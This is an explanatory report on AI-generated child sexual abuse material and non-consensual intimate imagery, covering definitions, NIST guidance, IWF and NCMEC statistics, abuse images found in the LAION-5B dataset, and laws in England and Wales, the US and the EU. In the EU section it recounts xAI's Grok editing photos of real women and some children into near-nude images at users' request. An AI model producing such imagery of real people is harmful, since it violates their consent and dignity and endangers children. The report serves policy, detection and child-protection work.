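# CSAM and NCII: AI-generated sexual abuse imagery as harm categories in AI policy

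## What the two terms cover and how they entered AI policy

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that depicts the sexual abuse of a person under 18. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult, made or shared without that person's consent. Both problems are older than generative AI, and both terms cover photographs as well as generated pictures. Since about 2022, freely available image models have let people with little technical skill produce such imagery in quantity. US government guidance on AI now lists the two harms together, sometimes in the same document as weapons and cyberattacks, although the definition of CSAM depends on the person's age and that of NCII on consent.

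### Four tests and four cases

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) divides the field first by the perceived age of the person depicted, with the line at 18. A person invented by a model has no date of birth, so an assessor can judge age only by appearance.

Consent determines whether an intimate image of an adult is NCII, but it is irrelevant to CSAM because children cannot give it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, noted in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that an image does not usually show whether the person in it agreed. Software that recognises nudity therefore cannot, by itself, recognise NCII.

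NCII must depict a real, identifiable person, but some definitions of CSAM have no such requirement. How closely a generated figure must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable is unsettled. Mai and colleagues found no guidance that sets a degree of similarity or lists which features count. They describe a study that compared synthetic faces with the real faces in the training data. Using a similarity threshold, the study found matches in every dataset, but human reviewers rejected some of them, including matches between images with no visible face.

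Realism matters mainly for CSAM. UK law treats a generated image as a photograph if nobody can tell it from one, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a review of 2025 data by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline that finds abuse imagery online and has it removed. Cartoon-like images fall into a separate category of prohibited content, which is also illegal. German law is narrower and criminalizes only some acts involving cartoon-like depictions, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026).

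Applied to four images, the tests give these results:

| Sexual image | CSAM? | NCII? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photo of a real adult | No | Yes, if the adult is identifiable and did not consent |
| Altered photo of a real child | Yes | Some authors and laws also say yes |
| Photorealistic child who does not exist | Under some definitions, including the UK's | No |
| Adult who does not exist | No | No |

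The altered photos are typically made by nudification, the use of AI to remove or alter the clothing in an ordinary picture of a real person. The technique is the same at any age, but the result is classed as CSAM if the person is 17 and as NCII if the person is 18. Writers disagree about whether the child's picture also counts as NCII. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts it in both categories, while other writers keep NCII for adults. Two tallies that follow different conventions can therefore include the same image.

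How to treat sexual images of invented children is contested, and in the United States a 2002 Supreme Court ruling protects some of them as speech. Sexual images of invented adults seem easy to classify unless the figure resembles a real person or looks younger than 18.

### The names that went and the names that remain

Specialists have largely dropped the terms "child pornography" and "revenge porn". Ding and colleagues explain that activists object to "pornography" because the word falsely implies consent and legitimacy, and a child cannot consent at all. The word "abuse" makes the lack of consent explicit. "Child pornography" still appears in legislation, including in the title of the EU's 2011 directive on the subject.

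"Revenge porn" is also a poor term because revenge is often not the motive. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) reviews earlier research and lists money as one of the main motives, along with curiosity, power and the wish to demean or silence someone. The legal scholars McGlynn and Rackley argued in 2016 for "image-based sexual abuse" instead.

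"Image-based sexual abuse" is now the broadest of several competing terms. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat NCII as one form of it, and use "synthetic non-consensual explicit imagery" for NCII that is both artificial and sexually explicit. They list seven other labels that researchers have used for much the same material, and they see no consensus. "Explicit" is narrower than "intimate", so a study of explicit imagery and a law about intimate imagery may cover different pictures. Some authors also use NCII only for making an image, while Ding and colleagues include sharing it and threatening to make or share it.

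The main term related to CSAM is "child sexual exploitation material". It includes pictures that show no abuse but that someone uses to sexualise a child, such as a family snapshot circulating on a pornographic website.

### From an executive order to NIST's guidance

In US AI policy, the pairing of CSAM and NCII goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.5, on synthetic content, gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on standards and techniques for six purposes. Most of these concern provenance (authenticating, labelling and detecting content). The fourth is to stop generative models from making CSAM or "non-consensual intimate imagery of real individuals", which the order says includes digital depictions of an identifiable person's body.

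The words "real individuals" apply only to NCII, so on the natural reading, the drafters allowed CSAM to include images in which no real child appears. They grouped both harms with watermarking and labeling, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in a separate section, 4.4, about what AI might enable people to build.

NIST responded to section 4.5 with its synthetic-content report, NIST AI 100-4, published in November 2024. The report's summary repeats the order's phrase almost word for word, but its glossary defines neither term. One chapter covers preventive measures for both harms, and NIST acknowledges there that the measures do not work equally well for each. A list of blocked words can catch known CSAM terminology but helps less with NCII, because a request doesn't show that consent is missing. Safeguards against CSAM are harder to test, because a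 developer who tries to generate it for a test may be committing a crime.

In this report NIST uses the term "AIG-CSAM" for AI-generated CSAM because practitioners already did. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human (ATIH), for example, had used the abbreviation in comments they sent to NIST under the order.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1) came earlier, in July 2024, and responded to a different instruction, section 4.1 of the order. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The eleventh, "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", covers both harms from section 4.5 but words them differently. It adds "synthetic" to CSAM and limits NCII to images "of adults", where the order says "real individuals", a phrase that could include children. The longer description of the same risk drops "synthetic"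 and calls NCII "illegal". These differences don't look like deliberate changes of policy, but a company following one text would draw the boundaries slightly differently from a company following another.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, NIST had also included the two harms in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse. Research papers by Mai et al. and Ding et al. still used both terms in 2026.

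### Does a wholly synthetic image harm a child?

NCII has a victim by definition, but some definitions of CSAM don't require a real child. Some people conclude that a wholly synthetic image, one that depicts no actual person, harms nobody. The philosophers Moen and Sterri explored this argument in 2018, before current image models existed. They suggested that such material may not be inherently harmful where no real child is involved, and that it could prevent some offences by giving people with a sexual interest in children another outlet.

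Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) set out to rebut this argument in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They found few unequivocal advocates of it in peer-reviewed journals, but they report anecdotally that it causes friction inside technology companies, where some staff treat sexual images of fictional minors as a lower priority. Some of their replies to the argument have much more evidence behind them than others.

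The best-documented reply is that offenders reuse the likenesses of real children. IWF analysts often see new images of well-known victims, and in 2025 they found subscription sites that offered models of particular children, some of them clearly based on known victims. In a Thorn survey cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. British children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), though some of those images may not have been made with AI.

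The practice is real, but it does not strictly answer the objection, because a picture with a real child's likeness is not wholly synthetic. It still matters in practice. A viewer who does not recognise a face cannot conclude that it does not belong to a real person, so an exemption for images that show no real person would be very hard to apply.

The burden on investigators does answer the objection directly. Even images that resemble no specific child can take time away from the search for real victims, as NIST noted in AI 600-1, because investigators have to establish whether there is a child to find. This is getting harder, because generated images look more like ordinary photographs. Analysts at the IWF used to treat a polished, airbrushed look as a sign of AI, but in 2025 they found that many generated images are now grainy and badly lit. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that platforms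 do not always mark AI material as such when they report it to the US clearing house. The argument is convincing, and people who do the work describe the problem, but neither they nor NIST estimate how many hours are lost or rescues delayed. It also applies only to photorealistic images, since a cartoon would not lead investigators to search for a child.

Normalisation, the claim that synthetic material makes abuse seem acceptable and draws users towards worse images or towards children, has the weakest evidence of the three. Ó Ciardha and colleagues rely partly on a 2022 study by Insoll and colleagues, which found that CSAM users who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. This correlation among existing CSAM users does not show whether viewing led to seeking contact or the reverse, or whether generated images have the same effect.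 Some population studies associate wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending, but these natural experiments are also weak evidence because much else was changing at the same time.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues call the evidence of a direct link between harm-minimising beliefs and offending "scant". They conclude that anyone who calls AI-generated CSAM harmless should have to prove it. This burden of proof seems reasonable given what is at stake, but it leaves the causal question open. They do not rule out research on carefully controlled therapeutic material, provided it neither depicts real children nor derives from images of them.

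### What the Internet Watch Foundation's counts show

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse between January and June 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 40% more in half the time. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 2.8 times that of 2025. The IWF's annual review gives a slightly higher figure for 2025, 4,586, which was 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded that year. This difference is too small to affect the trend.

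In January 2026, the IWF announced in *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) that AI videos had risen 26,362%, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) gives a later count of 3,443 videos, a rise of 26,385%. Three extra videos added 23 percentage points because the 2024 base was only 13, so the percentages mean little. The counts themselves are still alarming, and the IWF placed 65% of the first 3,440 videos in Category A, its most severe grade.

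Images and videos totalled 8,029 in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If both years were counted the same way, the 2024 total was about 7,000, nearly all of it still images. Still images would then have fallen by roughly a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply, and part of the 2026 increase would be a recovery from a low year.

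A hotline's count records what its analysts found and judged illegal. It establishes a minimum for how much material was in circulation, and it can reveal changes in kind, such as the move to video. It does not measure prevalence, because the total depends on where analysts look, how many of them there are and what the public reports. It excludes images that somebody generates and never shares, and a generated image that passes for a photograph may be misclassified. The count also does not show how many children are depicted. The IWF warns that the same child may appear repeatedly, since some creators produce large sets depicting one child.

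Where researchers look can affect their figures more than any other factor. In 2023, the IWF searched one dark-web forum for a month and found more than 20,000 explicit images that it suspected were AI-made, a figure cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues. Analysts classed only a minority of the images as illegal.

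## The abuse images found in the LAION-5B training dataset

Image generators are trained on large collections of captioned pictures, mostly taken from the open web. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher showed that LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections, included links to photographs of real child sexual abuse. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model that anyone can download and modify, were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

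### A list of links

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It collected the address of each image and the text describing it, then used software to discard pairs whose text did not match the image, leaving about 5.85 billion pairs. Each entry includes metadata such as a score for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. LAION did not distribute the images, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them from the original websites.

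Someone who has only LAION-5B's list of links holds no abuse images, and it is unclear how US law treats links to them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). Anyone who downloaded the pictures possesses any abuse images that were still online at the time. LAION can delete a link, but the picture stays on the website that hosts it and in every copy already downloaded.

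### How Thiel searched the dataset

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel tried to measure how much CSAM the dataset linked to. He was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of technology. US law did not allow him to view the images, so he relied on software and on outside organisations that could legally view them. He explained the method in an interview for Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

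He started in September 2023 with a sample that an outsider had found suspicious, but none of it matched a known abuse image. He then chose the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted their web addresses to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service. The service fetched each picture itself, so Stanford's computers never downloaded any. It then computed a digital fingerprint that survives small alterations and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.

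Thiel sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff can lawfully view such material. They removed errors and noted cases where they could not judge the person's age. Thiel then looked for other entries that resembled the confirmed images and ran those through PhotoDNA as well. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 initial matches led to 2,773 similar entries, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA found 88 more matches among them, but only 43 were distinct pictures, and some appeared up to eight times.

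PhotoDNA can detect only images that have already been catalogued. To find new ones, Thiel ran unmatched pictures through a classifier made by Thorn and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. He also compared exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Any change to a file prevents an exact fingerprint from matching, but this method can identify an image even if its link is dead.

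About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, which left a large gap in his search. Abuse images probably disappear faster than most, so a model trained in 2022 may have learned from pictures that nobody could examine a year later. The search could also miss images that weren't on any list, or that LAION's software had wrongly scored as safe. Thiel called his result a significant undercount. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times what he had found, but the dead links alone support an increase of only 30 to 50%.

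His counts also leave out NCII. He said the dataset contained a lot of it, such as nude selfies that the people in them probably never wanted to publish, but matching images against a hash list of known CSAM would not find those.

### Why the counts differ

The two most common figures come from different stages of the search. 404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. The same story also mentions "at least 2,000" suspected entries. The Verge Today's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) gives 1,679, and the origin of that number is unclear. Thiel revised the report six times in the week after publication and again in April 2024, but the story predates all of those revisions. The abstract in Stanford's repository gives no total, only "many hundreds" of known images and many new candidates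 that outside parties verified.

The best minimum count of abuse images in LAION-5B is 1,008. LAION later described these as live links that Thiel had validated as either "CSAM" or "likely CSAM", so not every one is certain to be CSAM.

### Withdrawal and re-release

People at LAION had known about the risk since at least 2021, when its lead engineer told a researcher in a public chat that the group had tried to remove such links but could not guarantee that it had caught them all. In August 2022, somebody reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist said that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the dataset and had found none. This was weak reassurance, because hardly anyone could legally search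 for CSAM. Thiel argued that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while building the dataset by working with a child-safety organisation.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg only a day before publication and could have acted sooner with earlier notice. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first, although the 2022 report about a single caption had not led to quick action.

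If LAION had deleted only the suspect links, anyone could have identified them by comparing the old list with the new one. LAION therefore removed many other links along with the 2,236 suspect ones before releasing Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. One version omits about 65 million entries, and a stricter version omits 176 million, including most of the sexual content.

To find the suspect links, LAION used 16.2 million fingerprints from C3P and the IWF, and Thiel's own list. It reports 1,129 matches from C3P, 18 from the IWF and 1,714 from Thiel. These add up to 2,861, more than the total of 2,236 links, so some links presumably matched more than one list. LAION goes too far when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands. The figure is a limit only for images on those lists, and LAION compared exact fingerprints, so a resized copy of a listed image could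 have been missed. LAION is probably right that many of the 2,236 links were already dead.

None of this changed the models already trained on the original data, and Thiel thought those models were responsible for most of the harm. He wanted websites to stop distributing models based on an early version of Stable Diffusion unless the models had safeguards. At the end of December 2023, he estimated that there were thousands of such models and knew of none that had been withdrawn. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, replied that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of the dataset and that another firm had released the early version.

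Outsiders now have more trouble tracing training data because developers have become more secretive about their sources, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). It notes that the documentation for a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Much of the original list also survives in DataComp CommonPool, a later public dataset that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

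### What the images did to the models

Thiel showed that abuse images were in the data, but not that they made any model better at producing CSAM. To test that, researchers would have to train one model with the images and another without them, then compare what they generate. This comparison could involve generating CSAM, which is illegal in the United States even for research.

Thiel wrote that the images "likely" influence a model's output, but not necessarily by much, because a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. The Stanford Internet Observatory's headline, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, was less cautious, since Thiel had examined the dataset and not the files that a particular developer used. The headline is probably right about the earliest Stable Diffusion models, because Thiel said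 that their training data included the material with high unsafe scores, where he found most of the CSAM.

The 1,008 validated images amount to about one in every 5.8 million entries, so a large effect on a model's general abilities seems unlikely. The repeated images are more worrying because models are more likely to reproduce pictures that appear many times in their training data. Researchers have already made Stable Diffusion generate near-copies of some training images, so the clearest risk is to the children in the repeated photographs, whose likenesses could reappear in new material.

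### Would clean data be enough?

Removing every abuse image from the training data will not stop models from making CSAM if they can make it by combining lawful pictures. Researchers call this ability concept fusion and study it with harmless substitutes. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained image models on photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Some of the photographs showed people with blonde hair and others showed people wearing eyeglasses, but none showed both. The models could still generate blonde people in eyeglasses if they had seen enough examples.

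Cretu and colleagues (2025), whose work Kale and colleagues summarise, used eyeglasses as a stand-in for nudity. They removed 94% of the images of children from the training data, but their models could still generate children wearing eyeglasses. A filter that removed 94% of a million pictures of children would leave 60,000.

Offenders already use image models to produce CSAM, but it is unclear how much filtering would prevent this. The proxy experiments show that a filter can remove most examples of one concept and still fail to stop a model from combining it with another. They cannot identify a safe level for the real combination, which may require more or fewer examples than eyeglasses do. Eyeglasses are a fairly easy test because they are small and look much the same on anyone.

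The results suggest that developers should try to remove one of the two ingredients almost completely, usually adult sexual content, and not just search for a few thousand abuse images. Thiel took a similar view by the end of 2023, when he said that datasets needed much bigger changes than the deletion of some links. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B removes most, but not all, of the sexual content. Even a perfect filter would not be enough for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can train them further on whatever they like.

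Removing known abuse images is still worthwhile for the sake of the people in them. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that for a child whose abuse images are circulating, getting them excluded from anywhere, including datasets, is "massive".

### What NCMEC's AI-related reports counted

As more companies began scanning their training data, their reports distorted the best-known US statistic on AI and child abuse. NCMEC announced in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) that it had received 440,419 reports involving generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 a year earlier. Many people took these to be reports of AI-generated images, and Kale and colleagues still described them that way in 2026.

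Most of the reports came from Amazon and did not involve AI-generated images. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from a generated picture to a suspected match in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites a New York Times count of 485,000 reports for the same six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. By that count, which differs from NCMEC's, at least 78% of the reports involved no AI-generated CSAM.

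Few of Amazon's reports involved known abuse images either. The company had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches, its spokesperson said in *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star. In an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 of its 2025 training-data reports and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. It retracted the other 99.6%. If the error rate was the same all year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports from the first half of the year were genuine.

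A scanner this sensitive is useful for cleaning data, because a developer with billions of pictures can easily spare a million harmless ones, but it is a bad way to decide what to report. NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports, which did not include the origin of the images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that the company's reporting improved in early 2026.

In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the total for 2025 at 1.5 million reports, including 1.1 million from Amazon. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a later summary, has "more than 400,000", presumably because of Amazon's retraction, and divides them as follows:

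| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but too little information to say how | 200,000+ |

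In January, before NCMEC published this breakdown, Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". That now looks too optimistic, since more than 182,000 reports concern people who possessed, made or tried to make such material. But most of those reports are in the group of 145,000, and NCMEC does not say how often those users succeeded in making a new image.

The corrected total can still mislead. Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) compares it with the 4,700 reports of 2023, but AI's role in about half of the 2025 reports is unknown. NCMEC's count of files is a better guide to AI-generated material. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000.

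## What the law prohibits in England and Wales, the United States and the European Union

Photographs of real child sexual abuse are illegal in all three jurisdictions. The laws differ on images of children who do not exist, intimate images of adults, and the tools that produce either kind. The table gives the law as of early December 2026 unless an entry has its own date. Most entries for England and Wales and for US federal law follow Mai and colleagues.

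| Act | England and Wales | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making CSAM | Illegal | Illegal if it shows a real child or is obscene | National criminal law; the AI Act also bans using AI to make it |
| Making NCII | Illegal | No offence | National criminal law |
| Possessing CSAM | Illegal | Illegal, but one appeals court protects wholly synthetic images kept at home | National criminal law |
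| Possessing NCII | No specific offence | No offence | National criminal law |
| Distributing CSAM | Illegal | Illegal if it shows a real child or is obscene | National criminal law |
| Distributing NCII | Illegal | Illegal since May 2025 | National criminal law |
| Supplying a CSAM generator | Offence passed, but not in force in July 2026 | No offence | Banned in some cases since 2 December 2026 |
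| Supplying an NCII generator | Illegal since 29 June 2026 | No offence | Banned in some cases since 2 December 2026 |
| Permitted testing | Ministers can allow it, but no scheme operates yet | None | For CSAM, where national law allows it |

The EU column often refers to national law because EU criminal law mostly consists of directives, which require each member state to create offences in its own code.

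### England and Wales

The Protection of Children Act 1978 treats realistic generated images as photographs. It covers any "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning an image that "appears to be a photograph", according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Parliament added the term in 1994, and it covers the output of current image models without further amendment.

The law on intimate images of adults is newer. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult or ask someone else to create one, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), an overview by the law firm Kingsley Napley.

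None of these laws covered the image models that offenders adapt to produce CSAM and sell to others. The Home Office's factsheet describes one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Parliament responded with two new offences in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating CSAM. The thing can be a program, a data file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors must show that somebody made or adapted the thing for that use, so a general image model does not qualify just because it can produce CSAM. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. People who possess or supply such a thing have a defence if they can prove they neither knew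 nor had cause to suspect what it was.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers generators of intimate images of adults and uses a different test, which is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool to create such images. A supplier who intended a different use can therefore still be guilty. Consent matters only to the defence, which requires defendants to prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence.

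Section 99, the offence with the lower sentence, has applied since 29 June 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October. Section 72 had no start date at the end of July. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* brings only certain provisions into force automatically and lets ministers set the dates for most of the others, although Kingsley Napley gives 29 June as the date for the whole Act. Until section 72 takes effect, a person can lawfully possess a model adapted to make CSAM, even though using it to make a single image is a crime.

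Section 111 lets ministers write regulations that give a defence, subject to conditions, to people authorised to test whether AI systems can produce illegal imagery. Ministers have had this power since 29 June 2026, but Mai and colleagues report that the defence is not yet operational.

The defence can cover offences involving CSAM, CSAM generators, and the creation or sharing of intimate images of adults, but the list of offences it can cover omits section 99. Unless ministers extend the list, a tester who turned a model into a nudification tool to see how easily it could be done might need another defence.

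### Wholly synthetic images in US law

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what Congress can prohibit. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of CSAM even when it is not obscene, because producing it involves abusing a child and circulating it adds to the harm. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that an image made without a child is not a record of abuse. It did not rule on altered photographs of real children, which it considered closer to the images in *Ferber*.

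Congress then turned to obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. The PROTECT Act of 2003 bans obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. Courts apply the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), under which a work is obscene if an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthily sexual) interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that this judgement depends on context and cannot be made from the image alone.

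In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026, published by Law.co), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered how the 2003 law applies to AI images kept at home. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor. Police traced the account to Anderegg. The government alleges that he generated hundreds of such images on his laptop, but concedes that none of the images behind the charges shows a real child.

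Anderegg faced four charges: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026.

The judges started from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material in one's own home. The government argued that Anderegg's case was different because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the model from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults, but the judges found that the ruling depended on the films being in the home, not on what they showed.

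The Supreme Court made an exception to *Stanley* in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which lets states punish people for possessing CSAM at home. That exception exists to protect the children in the pictures, and Anderegg's pictures showed no real children. The government gave four reasons for punishing him anyway: offenders use such images to groom children, the images may normalise abuse, a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people who possess real CSAM.

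The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and child abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had only repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive.

Anderegg still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. Oddly, this means prosecutors can charge someone with making an image at home but not with possessing it there. The appeal concerned only possession, so the court did not decide whether the production charge is constitutional.

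Two of the three judges also asked for more guidance from the Supreme Court. Judge Lee quoted Justice Thomas, who suggested in 2002 that the government might be allowed to restrict some lawful images if it could no longer prove which pictures showed real children. That difficulty of proof seems the best reason to revisit *Ashcroft*, because fakes are much more realistic than they were in 2002 and the evidence that they normalise abuse is still weak.

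### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main US federal law on NCII is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which took effect on 19 May 2025. The Act criminalizes publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or generated. Mai and colleagues note that it does not cover making or possessing such an image, and that it protects children only if they are identifiable.

The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to enforce this duty since 19 May 2026. In Britain, section 100 of the Crime and Policing Act sets the same deadline for removing a reported image. According to Kingsley Napley, executives could go to prison if their company ignores a removal order from Ofcom, the communications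 regulator.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object mainly to the removal duty. A platform with two days to decide whether a picture is consensual has good reason to delete it without much checking, so people could file false requests to suppress lawful pornography, journalism or satire. Supporters reply that intimate images spread within hours, and that each request needs a signature and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent.

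That reply is only partly convincing. The Act has no specific penalty for false requests, and it shields platforms that delete lawful images in good faith. A short deadline is still reasonable, because removing an image weeks later does little for the victim. But a penalty for knowingly false requests would make misuse less likely.

### The European Union's two tests

Regulation 2026/1744 added new prohibitions to the EU's AI Act, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from the international association of abuse hotlines, describes two situations in which a provider's AI system is illegal:

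- The provider specifically intends the system to generate or manipulate CSAM.
- CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible output, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The rules also ban the intentional use of any AI system to make CSAM. They apply to providers outside the EU that put their systems on the EU market. National law can exempt people who do not act "without right", which may include some criminal investigators and authorised testers. The same regulation contains a matching prohibition for non-consensual intimate imagery.

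The Grok episode shows why the EU prohibition extends beyond systems intended to produce such imagery. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared to be wearing very little. Grok is a general-purpose assistant, so a ban limited to purpose-built nudification tools would probably have missed it. A provider in the same position today would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

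The EU is also revising its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. INHOPE reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement in June 2026. The new text covers AI-generated CSAM and AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce it. It still needs formal adoption, after which member states must write it into national law.

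### A ban on intent or on missing safeguards

A ban based on the maker's intent leaves ordinary developers alone, but intent is hard to prove. If police seize a laptop that holds a model but no prompts, pictures or advertisements, they could show what the model can do but not why anyone made it. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions for supplying generators in either England and Wales or the United States, so no court has settled how much evidence is enough. An offender can also combine a general model with a small file that adds one person's likeness, and neither part is clearly an abuse generator by itself.

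US state laws differ in which tools they cover. Texas bans AI systems made with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, a ban that a developer might escape by pointing to one other use. Tennessee bans tools designed to produce CSAM. Minnesota prohibits the owner of a service from letting users nudify an identifiable person, whatever the service is for, unless doing so takes substantial skill on the user's part.

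A safeguards test covers more products than an intent test and does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Mai and colleagues describe a study that tested whether 155 face-swap services would put a face on a nude image, and 70% did. Showing that each of those services had no working filter would be much easier than the slow work of proving that its company intended it for abuse.

It is hard to decide which safeguards are adequate and how much tinkering counts as "significant technical modification". These questions matter most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what users do with them after download. If a small add-on file counts as significant modification, many developers of open-weight models will fall outside the rule; otherwise, they may be responsible for tools they no longer control. Regulators also have to try to defeat a safeguard to find out whether it works,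 so this kind of ban depends heavily on lawful testing.

Section 99 of the British Act combines the two approaches. A court first asks what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, and considers the supplier's precautions only as a defence. A general-purpose editor with poor safeguards might therefore fall outside section 99 at the first step, while the EU rule could still prohibit it.

A legal test based on safeguards seems better for companies that run a service, since they can see and block requests. A test based on intent suits individuals who adapt models for abuse, because they have no safeguards to assess and their advertising often shows their purpose. The EU will have both kinds of rule for CSAM if it adopts the revised directive.

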